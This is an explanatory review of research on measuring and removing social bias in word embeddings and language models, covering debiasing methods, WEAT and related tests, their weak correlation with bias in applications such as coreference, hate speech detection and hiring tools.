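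Changing the training text can also leave a stereotype in place. Dev and Phillips randomly swapped the words in 75 gendered pairs in Wikipedia, so that "he was a doctor" would become "she was a doctor" about half the time. Vectors trained on the new text still contained gender bias. They infer that the swaps missed less explicit signs of gender.

### Passing one test and failing another

Lauscher and colleagues responded to Gonen and Goldberg by testing debiased embeddings for implicit bias with clustering and a classifier, and by running WEAT on the same lists.

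They also introduced the Bias Alignment Model (BAM), which borrows a technique for matching the embeddings of two languages. BAM treats the words in one target list as if they were translations of the words in the other. It finds a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that turns or reflects the whole space, without changing any distances, so that the first list lands as close as possible to the second. It then averages the original space $\mathbf{X}$ with the transformed copy:

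$$\mathrm{BAM}(\mathbf{X}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{X} + \mathbf{X}\mathbf{W})$$

If $\mathbf{W}$ reverses the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, (0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.8, 0.6), and the average of the two is (0, 0.6). Here BAM has the same effect as deleting the first direction. When $\mathbf{W}$ turns a direction by less than 180 degrees, averaging shortens it instead of deleting it.

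A third method, DebiasNet, trains a neural network to make both target lists equally close to the attribute words, with a penalty for moving the vectors too far. The table gives the results for fastText vectors on WEAT 8, the science and arts test. The last column is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between cosines and people's ratings of word similarity.

| Method | WEAT $d$ | Result at the 5% level | Clustering accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Word similarity |
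|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | Fail | 100% | 100% | 73.8 |
| GBDD | 0.96 | Fail | 62.9% | 50.0% | 73.8 |
| BAM | 0.10 | Pass | 99.8% | 100% | 70.4 |
| DebiasNet | 0.05 | Pass | 99.8% | 100% | 65.1 |
| BAM, then GBDD | 0.18 | Pass | 65.1% | 65.3% | 70.2 |

The embedding debiased with BAM passed WEAT with a $d$ of 0.10, although the classifier could still separate the two lists perfectly. With GBDD, the classifier did no better than guessing, but the embedding failed WEAT.

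However, the targets are science and arts words, so, as with the Arabic embeddings, the high accuracies are not evidence of hidden gender bias. GBDD also derived its direction from such words, so it removed a difference between those subjects rather than between men and women. Gonen and Goldberg's experiment is more informative about gender because they chose and labelled their words by gender lean.

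Results also varied with the word lists and the embedding. On the flowers and insects test, GBDD cut the $d$ of the fastText vectors from 1.67 to 0.08, while BAM only reduced it to 1.57. GloVe vectors still failed WEAT 8 after BAM ($d$ = 1.08) and after BAM followed by GBDD ($d$ = 0.98), although Lauscher and colleagues report that combinations of methods robustly remove both kinds of bias.

One embedding, trained with a version of word2vec, passed WEAT 8 before any debiasing but did very badly on Dev and Phillips's Embedding Coherence Test (ECT). The version of ECT that Lauscher and colleagues used ranks the attribute words by their closeness to the average science vector, ranks them again by closeness to the average arts vector, and correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean no bias by this measure, and the embedding scored −0.24.

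Debiasing can even create an association. Lauscher and colleagues applied corrections learned from English to other languages. German fastText vectors had passed WEAT 8 with a $d$ of 0.05, but one of the corrections, BAM, changed it to −0.97, so that science was now more associated with female terms. The researchers suspect the correction was too strong for vectors that had shown no such bias.

### Using one list twice

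On the DebIE platform, users choose an embedding and a bias specification, run the tests, debias the embedding, and run the tests again. Friedrich and colleagues describe the debiasing step as using the specification chosen earlier, so the evaluation can be circular, with the same words used to decide what the method removes and to measure its success. When the two target lists are far apart compared with the spread within each, the direction that GBDD removes points nearly along the line between their averages. Removing it eliminates most of the difference that WEAT measures on those lists, but the effect on other words may be much smaller.

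In some evaluations, the result follows from the algebra alone. Because $\mathbf{b}$ has length 1, the component of a debiased vector along $\mathbf{b}$ is

$$(\mathbf{x} - \langle\mathbf{x},\mathbf{b}\rangle\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{b} = \langle\mathbf{x},\mathbf{b}\rangle - \langle\mathbf{x},\mathbf{b}\rangle = 0$$

This is true of any vector, so the zero provides no information about stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise prove that Hard Debiasing reduces bias to zero on the word pairs it equalises. Their crowd workers were a more independent check, but the analogies were still based on *she* and *he*, one of the ten pairs used to define the gender direction.

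Testing with held-out words, which play no part in the debiasing, can expose the problem. If a developer finds the gender direction with *he* and *she* and then tests with *Greg* and *Amy*, a low score shows that the correction extends at least to those names. Gonen and Goldberg's tests with first names come close to using held-out words. Only one of their 16 names, *John*, was among the ten pairs that defined the direction for Hard Debiasing, and the associations were still significant.

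Lauscher and colleagues deliberately kept the original WEAT lists for testing and debiased with similar words. An algorithm supplied *astrophysics* and *biochemistry* for the science list. It also put *untried* on the arts list, probably because *novel* can mean new. But these words were near neighbours of the test words, so a good result would show only that the correction extends to very similar words, and would be little evidence about a word like *nurse*.

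Testing on new words doesn't help if the test measures only the deleted direction. To evaluate their removal of grammatical gender, Xiao and Li used five-fold cross-validation, which sets aside a different fifth of the data for testing each time. But they measured the nouns along the same direction they had removed, where every noun must score zero after the removal. A separate score for whether job titles kept their gender meaning avoids this problem.

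*Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) includes a test on 40 items, chosen from a set of 440 because their gendered word pairs had not appeared in training. Each item has one word pair that is gendered by definition, one stereotyped pair and two neutral pairs. The pair that is gendered by definition should align best with the difference between *he* and *she*. The test is partly independent, since it uses new word pairs but still depends on *he* and *she*.

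*Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) reports that longer word lists debiased word embeddings better, though the results were less clear for language models. A developer therefore needs a broad list for debiasing and a different one for testing.

### Debiasing research in 2025 and 2026

Deleting a direction is still common. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python software package, includes this method and notes that users generally remove just one direction. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) lets users set the strength of Hard Debiasing for each group of words, but the method still depends on an axis defined by words such as *man* and *mother*.

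Removing more directions does not reliably solve the problem. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) deleted increasing numbers of gender directions from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation among the gendered word pairs, and the first ten for more than 93%. Deleting only the first brought "direct bias", the average component of neutral words along a gender direction, close to zero. This result is almost guaranteed because the measure and the debiasing use nearly the same direction.

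Deleting any one direction on its own had little effect on the WEAT score. As Kresin and colleagues deleted further directions, the score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, and words kept fewer of their original nearest neighbours. A developer who keeps deleting directions until the embedding passes WEAT may therefore lose useful meaning.

In January 2026, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag extended debiasing to combinations of gender and race in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*. They added or joined the vectors of gender and race terms to make more than 1,600 compound identities. They then reduced the components of these compounds along two directions, warmth and competence, which describe stereotypes in a theory from social psychology. They derived each direction from 15 pairs of opposites, such as *able* and *unable*.

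In all three embeddings that Kocadag and colleagues studied, ECT scores for the compounds were about 0.998 or higher. Such scores would suggest near-perfect debiasing if ECT had been used as in earlier research, but Kocadag and colleagues used it to compare rankings before and after debiasing. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022), whose approach they followed, describes the original test as a comparison between two groups, for example of how closely each is associated with various professions.

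Suppose the average vector for men is closest to *engineer*, then *clerk*, then *nurse*, and the average for women has the opposite order. The original ECT gives −1, the worst possible score. If a debiasing method then changes nothing, the before-and-after version gives 1, the best. A high score on that version shows that debiasing preserved the rankings, including any stereotypes they contained.

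Their second measure is the share of analogies that the embedding completes correctly after debiasing. For the compounds, this share averaged about 3% with word2vec, 11% with GloVe and 13% with Numberbatch, an embedding that draws on a database of general knowledge. The results include no scores for the compounds before debiasing, so they do not show how much debiasing raised or lowered them.

Kocadag and colleagues present both measures as tests of whether the embeddings remain useful, and the ECT scores support the claim that debiasing kept the rankings stable. Neither measure shows whether bias against Black women, for example, has decreased. Kocadag and colleagues ran no WEAT, clustering or application test, and they acknowledge that hidden bias can persist in other directions.

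### When is it legitimate to tell the words apart?

High clustering accuracy does not always indicate a harmful stereotype. An embedding needs some gender information to represent *mother* or *ovarian cancer* correctly, and Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately preserved it. They also wanted to keep ordinary associations among fashion words and among football words, even though each topic leans toward one gender. *Mathematician* and *geometry* both lean male, but they are similar mainly because mathematicians study geometry. Lauscher and colleagues similarly note that someone might want an embedding to treat flowers and insects as equally pleasant but still distinguish a tulip from an ant.

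This objection applies to some of Gonen and Goldberg's evidence. They removed words that were gendered by definition, but *breastfeeding* and *bra* remained among the most female words. Several of the most male words, such as *rookie* and *teammates*, come from sport. An algorithm that sorted words by topic could therefore have reproduced part of the gender split. Gonen and Goldberg did not measure how much of the 92.5% accuracy came from legitimate differences in meaning and how much from stereotypes.

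Gonen and Goldberg are more concerned with what a system could do with the remaining gender information. A classifier trained on past hiring decisions might learn to favor words that tend to appear on men's résumés, and so prefer men, even if it never saw *he* or *she*. This could happen whether *rookie* leans male because of a stereotype or because newspapers mostly cover men's sport. Their experiments show that such cues survive debiasing, but they did not test whether a hiring system would use them.

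## Does a word-list score predict bias in an application?

To find out whether an application uses the stereotypes in its word vectors, researchers have to build it and measure how it treats different groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this with hundreds of trained models and found that WEAT scores did not reliably predict an application's bias. Katô and Miyao (2024) replied in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the word lists and the application tests had mostly measured different stereotypes. When they matched the words to the application, they found a strong correlation for one task and almost none for another.

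### Making an embedding more or less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many embeddings with different amounts of bias to calculate a correlation. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, then either debiased them or "overbiased" them by strengthening a stereotype. After each change, they measured WEAT again and retrained the application.

In one of their two methods, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed sentences from the training text. To debias the vectors, they removed some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To overbias them, they removed some that go against it, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". They limited the cuts to less than 5% of the text.

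The other method, Attract-Repel, changes the vectors after training. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, designed it to add dictionary knowledge to an embedding. It pulls synonyms such as *intelligent* and *brilliant* together and pushes antonyms such as *vacant* and *occupied* apart. The algorithm works through the word pairs in small batches. For a pair of synonyms with vectors $\mathbf{x}_l$ and $\mathbf{x}_r$, it tries to reduce the penalty

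$$\max(0,\; \delta + \mathbf{x}_l\cdot\mathbf{t}_l - \mathbf{x}_l\cdot\mathbf{x}_r)$$

and a matching penalty for $\mathbf{x}_r$. Here $\mathbf{t}_l$ is the vector closest to $\mathbf{x}_l$ among the other words in the batch, and $\delta$ is a margin. The penalty reaches zero once the synonym is closer than that other word by at least the margin. For antonyms the rule is reversed, so each word should be further from its antonym than from the most distant other word in the batch. A third term penalises moving any vector far from its original position, which helps preserve the rest of its meaning.

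Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the dictionary pairs with pairs based on stereotypes. To debias an embedding, they treated *she* and *analyst* as synonyms and *she* and *housekeeper* as antonyms. To overbias it, they did the opposite. As an invented example, suppose the dot product of *she* and *analyst* is 0.2, the dot product of *she* and its closest other word is 0.3, and the margin is 0.6. The penalty is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the algorithm raises the first dot product to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.2, the penalty falls to zero.

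They avoided methods that delete a gender direction, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that such methods leave most of a word's neighbours in place. Plots of the altered embeddings confirmed that resampling and Attract-Repel did change which words clustered together.

### Pronouns and hate speech

The first application was coreference resolution, the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," the pronoun refers to the physician, and would still do so if it were *she*. A system that relies on stereotypes might correctly link *he* to the physician but link *she* to the secretary.

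The test sentences came from WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. WinoBias contains 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations and uses US labour statistics to decide which gender each occupation is stereotypically linked to. In these statistics, women make up 2% of carpenters and 95% of secretaries. In Type 1 sentences, such as the one about the physician, only the meaning shows whom the pronoun refers to. In Type 2 sentences, grammar helps as well: "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." The bias score is the system's performance on stereotypical sentences minus its performance on the same sentences with the pronoun's gender swapped.

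The second application was hate speech detection, in English and Spanish. For English, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither. For Spanish, they looked at hate speech against women and against migrants, using the word lists they had rebuilt for Spanish.

The researchers measured how much precision and recall differed between groups. A hate speech detector's precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and its recall is the share of hateful tweets that it flags. Low recall for a group means that the detector misses much of the abuse aimed at that group, and low precision means that many of the tweets it flags for that group are not hateful.

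### No correlation that held everywhere

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues plotted WEAT scores against application bias for 32 combinations of task, embedding algorithm, word list and performance gap. If WEAT reliably predicted application bias, lower scores would have accompanied smaller gaps in every combination.

The correlation was clearest in coreference resolution with word2vec, where it was positive and moderate for both precision and recall. With fastText it was not significant. For English hate speech detection there was no overall relationship, but the results for recall depended on which of two methods was used to alter the embeddings. A lower WEAT score tended to go with a smaller recall gap after Attract-Repel and a larger one after resampling, so a developer could not have told from a lower score alone whether the detector had become fairer.

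In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation under any condition, and with fastText the correlation for precision was negative. For migrants, a few correlations appeared under narrow conditions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that the one positive result, for recall, was noise because they had fewer data points in Spanish.

Even the unaltered embeddings led to different biases. With fastText, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. The training tweets were the same, so the choice of embedding algorithm reversed the direction of the gap.

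Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that fastText behaves less predictably because it builds word vectors from pieces of words. The vector for *childish* includes the pieces that make up *child*, so changing one word also affects others that share its pieces. They conclude that researchers should test applications directly instead of using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

### Katô and Miyao's reply

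WEAT 7 measures how strongly gender is associated with mathematics and the arts, whereas WinoBias tests for gender stereotypes about occupations. An embedding could associate men with algebra while placing *physician* equally close to *he* and *she*. The lack of correlation might therefore show only that stereotypes about school subjects don't predict stereotypes about jobs well, and a word list about jobs might predict WinoBias results better.

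To test this, Katô and Miyao took their words from the applications' own test data. For coreference resolution, the targets were WinoBias's stereotypically male and female occupations, and the attributes were *he* and *him* against *she* and *her*. For hate speech, they selected words typical of each group and of hateful and harmless tweets. They also compared tweets that a language model classified as white-sounding with those it classified as African-American-sounding.

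For each algorithm and set of words, the researchers compared 45 versions of the embedding: the original, 20 made by resampling the text and 24 made with different Attract-Repel settings. They ranked the versions by WEAT score and by application bias, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The ranges in the table cover gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall.

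| Application and bias | Word lists | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | Standard (WEAT 6–8) | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Coreference, gender | Matched | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | Standard (WEAT 6–8) | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, gender | Matched | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race | Standard (WEAT 3–5) | −0.07 to 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.08 |
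| Hate speech, race | Matched | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

For coreference resolution, matching the words turned almost no correlation into a very strong one. The result was as strong for fastText as for word2vec, so fastText's use of pieces of words is probably not the main reason that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation with it. For hate speech, matching made little difference. Only one of the 12 correlations with matched words was significant at the 5% level, a correlation of 0.33 between WEAT and the gender gap in recall with word2vec.

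Katô and Miyao also failed to reproduce the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for coreference with word2vec and the standard lists. However, they altered the embeddings with shorter word lists and a wider range of settings than the earlier study, and they used a different type of correlation.

Besides WEAT, they tested RNSB, which trains a small classifier on the attribute words and then checks how it rates the target words. With matched words, RNSB's correlation with coreference bias was 0.56 to 0.67, so how well a score predicts bias depends on its formula as well as its word list.

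### The matched words had two uses

In the matched condition, Katô and Miyao changed more than the words used for measuring bias. They also used an expanded version of the same words to alter the embeddings. Their coreference experiment therefore covers only two of four possible combinations:

| | Measured with occupations | Measured with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered with occupations** | 0.83 to 0.91 | Not reported |
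| **Altered with standard lists** | Not reported | −0.22 to 0.11 |

When Attract-Repel moves *physician* away from *he* and towards *she*, it changes the similarities that the matched WEAT measures. WinoBias tests how a system links the same words. Because the intervention directly affects both scores, a strong correlation between them is much easier to obtain.

The embeddings altered with standard lists have the opposite problem, because moving *algebra* and *poetry* may hardly affect *physician* and *secretary*. If the occupation words barely move, the coreference gap will show little systematic change for any word list to predict. The near-zero correlations may therefore reflect how the researchers altered the embeddings as well as how they measured them.

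Filling in the two missing cells would help separate these explanations. If the standard lists still failed to predict coreference bias in embeddings altered with occupations, the words used for measurement would clearly matter. The existing results show that changing the association between gender and occupations in the vectors changes how a coreference system behaves, but not that a matched score would correctly rank embeddings that differ for other reasons, such as two products trained on different text.

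### A score of zero and a gap of 0.1

Even if a word-list score correlates strongly with bias in an application, the application can still be biased when the score is zero. In Katô and Miyao's experiment, when the matched WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's F1 (which runs from 0 to 1) was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others.

The two findings are compatible because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together, not whether they reach zero together. Suppose the F1 gap were always 0.10 plus one-fifth of the WEAT score. The correlation would be 1, but an embedding with a WEAT score of zero would still produce an F1 gap of 0.10. Katô and Miyao warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT for this reason.

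The remaining gap could come from OntoNotes, the text collection used to train the coreference system. Zhao and colleagues found that more than 80% of the people it refers to with gendered pronouns are male. Mentions of men are also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. A system can learn stereotypical links between pronouns and occupations from such text, whatever the vectors contain.

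Zhao and colleagues measured the contributions of the vectors and the training text separately. They used the neural coreference system that the later studies adopted. The table gives the difference in F1, in percentage points, between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

| Version of the system | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced with placeholders | 21.3 | 16.1 |
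| Placeholders and debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Placeholders and added text with genders swapped | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Placeholders, debiased vectors and added text | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Using debiased vectors cut the Type 1 gap from 21.3 to 7.9 points. Adding a copy of the training text with the genders swapped reduced it to 1.1 points, a gap that was not statistically significant. A test of the vectors alone could not have revealed the bias that came from the training text.

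The debiased vectors came from the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which deletes a gender direction. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected this type of debiasing to change WEAT scores but not an application's behaviour. Here the behaviour changed a great deal, possibly because a coreference system has to match *he* or *she* with an occupation, and the deleted direction strongly affects how similar those words are. A system that sorts résumés without pronouns might rely more on the neighbouring words that the method leaves in place.

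Zhao and colleagues say that WinoBias can show that a system is biased, but that passing it may not show that the system is unbiased. Its sentences are also deliberately difficult. When they swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text, the neural system's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, because such text usually offers other clues. The size of an application's bias therefore depends on the text it processes.

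### Why hate speech is harder to predict

Katô and Miyao suggest that WEAT and WinoBias are unusually similar. WEAT measures whether *physician* is closer to *he* or *she*, and WinoBias tests whether a system links *physician* to *he* more readily than to *she*. A hate speech detector, by contrast, has to judge a whole tweet. A swear word can appear in a friendly message, and a hateful message may contain no swear words. The similarity between a group's words and hateful words therefore has only a small effect on the result. Katô and Miyao did not test this explanation directly.

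The choice of outcome can also hide a change in bias. Suppose a detector is applied to a set of African-American-sounding tweets, 40 of which are hateful (invented figures). It flags 40 tweets, and 30 of them really are hateful. In a more biased version, the words in these tweets are closer to hateful words, so the detector flags more of them:

| | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
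|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less biased vectors | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| More biased vectors | 34 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The number of people whose harmless tweets are flagged rises from 10 to 17, but F1 hardly moves because the loss of precision and the gain in recall cancel out. Katô and Miyao therefore expected the precision and recall gaps to move in opposite directions, and did not expect F1 gaps to correlate with WEAT. With matched words, all eight correlations between WEAT and the precision and recall gaps had the expected sign, but they were weak. The effect may be real but too small to be useful for prediction.

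Noise could also have weakened the correlations. Of the 15,000 English test tweets, only 1,837 targeted men and 1,594 targeted women. Gaps calculated from smaller groups vary more by chance, which makes any relationship with WEAT harder to detect.

### Language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied the same question for language models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They compared 19 models that are now old, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. One of their intrinsic measures was CEAT, which adapts WEAT for language models. They calculated how much each model's CEAT scores varied among social groups, then checked whether models with more variation also treated the groups more unequally in applications.

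When CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, its scores had a correlation of 0.21 with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text. Cao and colleagues replaced these with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from a set of online comments, and the correlation rose to 0.91. This figure comes from only 12 models, because the other seven were not suitable for generating text. For race, the correlation was 0.41 with either list.

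For models that classified comments as toxic or hateful, the new words raised the correlations, which had ranged from −0.12 to 0.28, to between 0.04 and 0.49. As in Katô and Miyao's study, matching helped much more in some tasks than in others. It could also make a prediction worse. For race, CEAT's correlation with the sentiment of generated text fell from 0.67 to −0.18 with the toxic words, because they were matched to toxicity rather than sentiment.

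The application measures were unstable too. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of sentences rated negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. Changing a setting unrelated to social groups could therefore change the result for the same model.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when developers reduce a language model's bias and then fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular task. In their studies of coreference and hate speech, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the static word vectors fixed while training the application. Fine-tuning, however, can change the language model itself, so it may restore an association that debiasing has removed.

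Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Before fine-tuning, they removed gender associations to different degrees with a method that subtracts bias directions. The model's preference for *he* or *she* in sentences about occupations declined, but the fine-tuned classifier behaved almost as it did without the removal. It was still 1.3 times as likely to identify surgeons correctly when their biographies used *he* as when they used *she*.

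The original model's biases did correlate with the classifier's, at 0.43 across occupations. But Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation, since it contained the same stereotypes as the original model's training text. In their analysis, a 10% increase in the share of *she* biographies for an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of correct identifications for women to those for men. Yet balancing the numbers of male and female biographies hardly changed the classifier either; a balanced set can still describe men and women differently.

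More recent experiments are less discouraging. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give more equal probabilities to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as who has trouble repaying loans. They then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment and credit risk. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the gap between men and women was smaller than without the first step, though many of the improvements were slight.

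In one severe exception, the gap in error rates between men and women nearly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.24, when Llama 3.1 predicted credit risk. On the questions about money, the average difference between the probabilities of the two answers had fallen from 0.56 to 0.06, so a developer who looked only at those questions would have expected a much fairer credit model.

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that such mismatches should not be surprising, because a model's associations can be completely independent of its fairness in a task. They found no correlation between the two in widely used models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), however, reports that bias does carry over from the original model to the prompted task when researchers measure it the same way in both. It attributes some earlier null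 results to different measures, much as Katô and Miyao did for static embeddings.

### What matching can repair

A matched list tests for the same stereotypes that matter in the application, which removes one reason for a misleading score. It can also save time. Katô and Miyao trained 216 coreference systems, each of which took about 75 minutes on a graphics processor. A developer with many altered versions of one embedding could use a matched list to discard the most biased ones before training anything.

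A developer who wants to use a WEAT score to predict bias in an application would first have to show that the score works for that application. Evidence that it works for coreference resolution is little evidence that it works for hate speech detection. To check, the developer would have to build several complete systems and measure their bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that looking for a combination of words, vectors and task in which WEAT is predictive may take as much work as testing the application directly.

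A test of a system's output also needs to match the application's task and the groups involved. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests of what current language models write or decide, and the tests ranked the models differently.

A better word list also cannot reveal bias that enters after the vectors are finished. Suppose a company tests an embedding with *nurse*, *engineer* and the other job titles it recruits for, and the WEAT score is zero. It then uses the embedding in a hiring tool trained on its own past decisions, in which managers often rejected qualified women. The tool can learn to repeat those rejections, but the WEAT score will still be zero because the vectors have not changed. To find the problem, the company has to compare how often the finished tool rejects qualified women and qualified men.

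## What do association tests show about current hiring and language models?

Recruitment software increasingly matches people to jobs with embeddings instead of keywords. An embedding model turns a whole CV into one vector and a job posting into another, and the software ranks the CVs by their cosine similarity to the posting. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes job boards that also use chat models to score vacancies against a candidate's profile and to explain why a job might suit someone.

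A tiny difference in cosine can move a CV many places in a ranking. Suppose a job posting has a cosine of 0.812 with a CV under the name Emily and 0.809 with the same CV under the name Lakisha (invented figures). If 30 other CVs fall between those two values, changing the name from Emily to Lakisha moves the applicant down 30 places. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan of a search system that ranks CVs this way, in which names associated with white people were favored in 85% of comparisons. An association test doesn't measure changes in rank, so a developer who runs only that test has to guess how names will affect the ranking.

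### Measuring bias in whole documents

In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) audited six embedding models of the kind that recruitment software uses. Yadav works for the staffing company Randstad, but none of the six was a Randstad production model. Yadav did not use WEAT because short word lists are a poor substitute for CVs and job descriptions.

Yadav used 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions. The bias score for each profession is the average cosine similarity across every pairing of a man's biography with a woman's. A higher score is supposed to mean less bias.

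Yadav's first analysis treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation, even though a thousand men and a thousand women make a million pairs from only 2,000 people. The largest profession produced about 290 million pairs, and a difference of 0.0046 between two models had a p-value of practically zero. Yadav noticed the mistake and switched to one score per profession, which leaves 28 observations for each model.

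The corrected analysis compared the model E5-Base, which scored 0.776, with two versions of it that had received further training. The version trained to tell relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones scored almost the same, at 0.764. The version trained to imitate the output of an existing model, a technique called knowledge distillation, scored 0.599, and its score was lower than E5-Base's in every profession.

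This is weaker evidence that distillation increases gender bias than it looks, because the score also falls when a model spreads *all* biographies further apart. Suppose men's biographies have an average cosine of 0.78 both with other men's and with women's, and further training lowers both averages to 0.60. The bias score drops by 0.18, although gender makes no difference before or after. Yadav checked for such effects with two common corrections for anisotropy, subtracting the average vector and removing the directions with the most variation. The difference between the models then became unstable and sometimes changed sign.

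Yadav also ran StereoSet, which checks whether a sentence lies closer to a stereotypical completion than to one that contradicts the stereotype. Distillation raised the preference for stereotypes about professions from 0.002 to 0.013 but lowered the preference for stereotypes about race from 0.009 to about zero. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias, but the evidence supports this for some stereotypes at most. The audit didn't measure whether any of the models would rank women's CVs lower.

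### Job titles that fail WEAT

WEAT's standard lists contain only single words, but its formula also works on whole documents. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, used job postings as the targets and the usual male and female terms, such as *son* and *daughter*, as the attributes. They wrote 40 postings with the help of a language model. Half had titles such as "Regional Director" and words like *competitive* and *decisive*, which psychologists call agentic. The other half had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator" and communal words like *supportive*.

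They ran WEAT on two embedding models, and the agentic postings were closer to the male terms in both. Then they asked six small chat models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a man or a woman. The last two columns of the table show how much lower the ratings were for agentic postings than for communal ones.

| Part of the posting | $d$, Gemma embedding | $d$, Qwen3 embedding | Drop for women | Drop for men |
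|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 1.42 | 1.45 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Description only | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Title and description | Not tested | Not tested | 0.82 | 0.26 (not significant) |

The titles showed at least as much bias on WEAT as the descriptions did. But when the chat models were given only the titles, the type of posting made no significant difference to their recommendations. A company that rewrote its job titles until they passed WEAT might therefore change the recommendations very little.

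A serious weakness of the comparison, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge, is that the embedding models and the chat models were different, so a title could have a strong gender association in one and a weak association in another. The difference for titles was also only non-significant, which does not show that any effect was small without an equivalence test.

Most of the difference between the sexes came from stronger recommendations of communal jobs to women. Communal jobs had an average rating of 7.53 for women and 7.11 for men, while agentic jobs had nearly equal ratings of 6.72 for women and 6.85 for men. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested the drops for women and men separately and did not report a direct test of whether 0.82 differs from 0.26.

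The results also depended on the task. When the same chat models played female job seekers and rated their interest in postings, they gave agentic and communal postings similar ratings, 8.35 and 8.47. A single WEAT score for the postings cannot predict the results of both tasks.

### Asking a chat model to sort words

Companies often keep the vectors inside their chat models private, so WEAT can't be run on them. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) describes a newer group of tests that look for associations in a model's answers instead.

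The best-known of these comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or group terms after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose between *boy* and *girl* for 14 school subjects. It wrote *boy* after five of the seven sciences and *girl* after five of the seven arts subjects. The score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

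$$\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{5}{7} - 1 \approx 0.43$$

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every word went to the stereotypical group. Bai and colleagues found associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models from 2023 and 2024. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same test to models that reason before they answer. As its title indicates, it reports a reduction in only some of the associations.

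Bai and colleagues then checked whether the associations predicted decisions. For example, GPT-4 would sort words about weddings and offices between Julia and Ben, then suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The odds of a stereotypical decision were 2.68 times as high for each extra point on the association score. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

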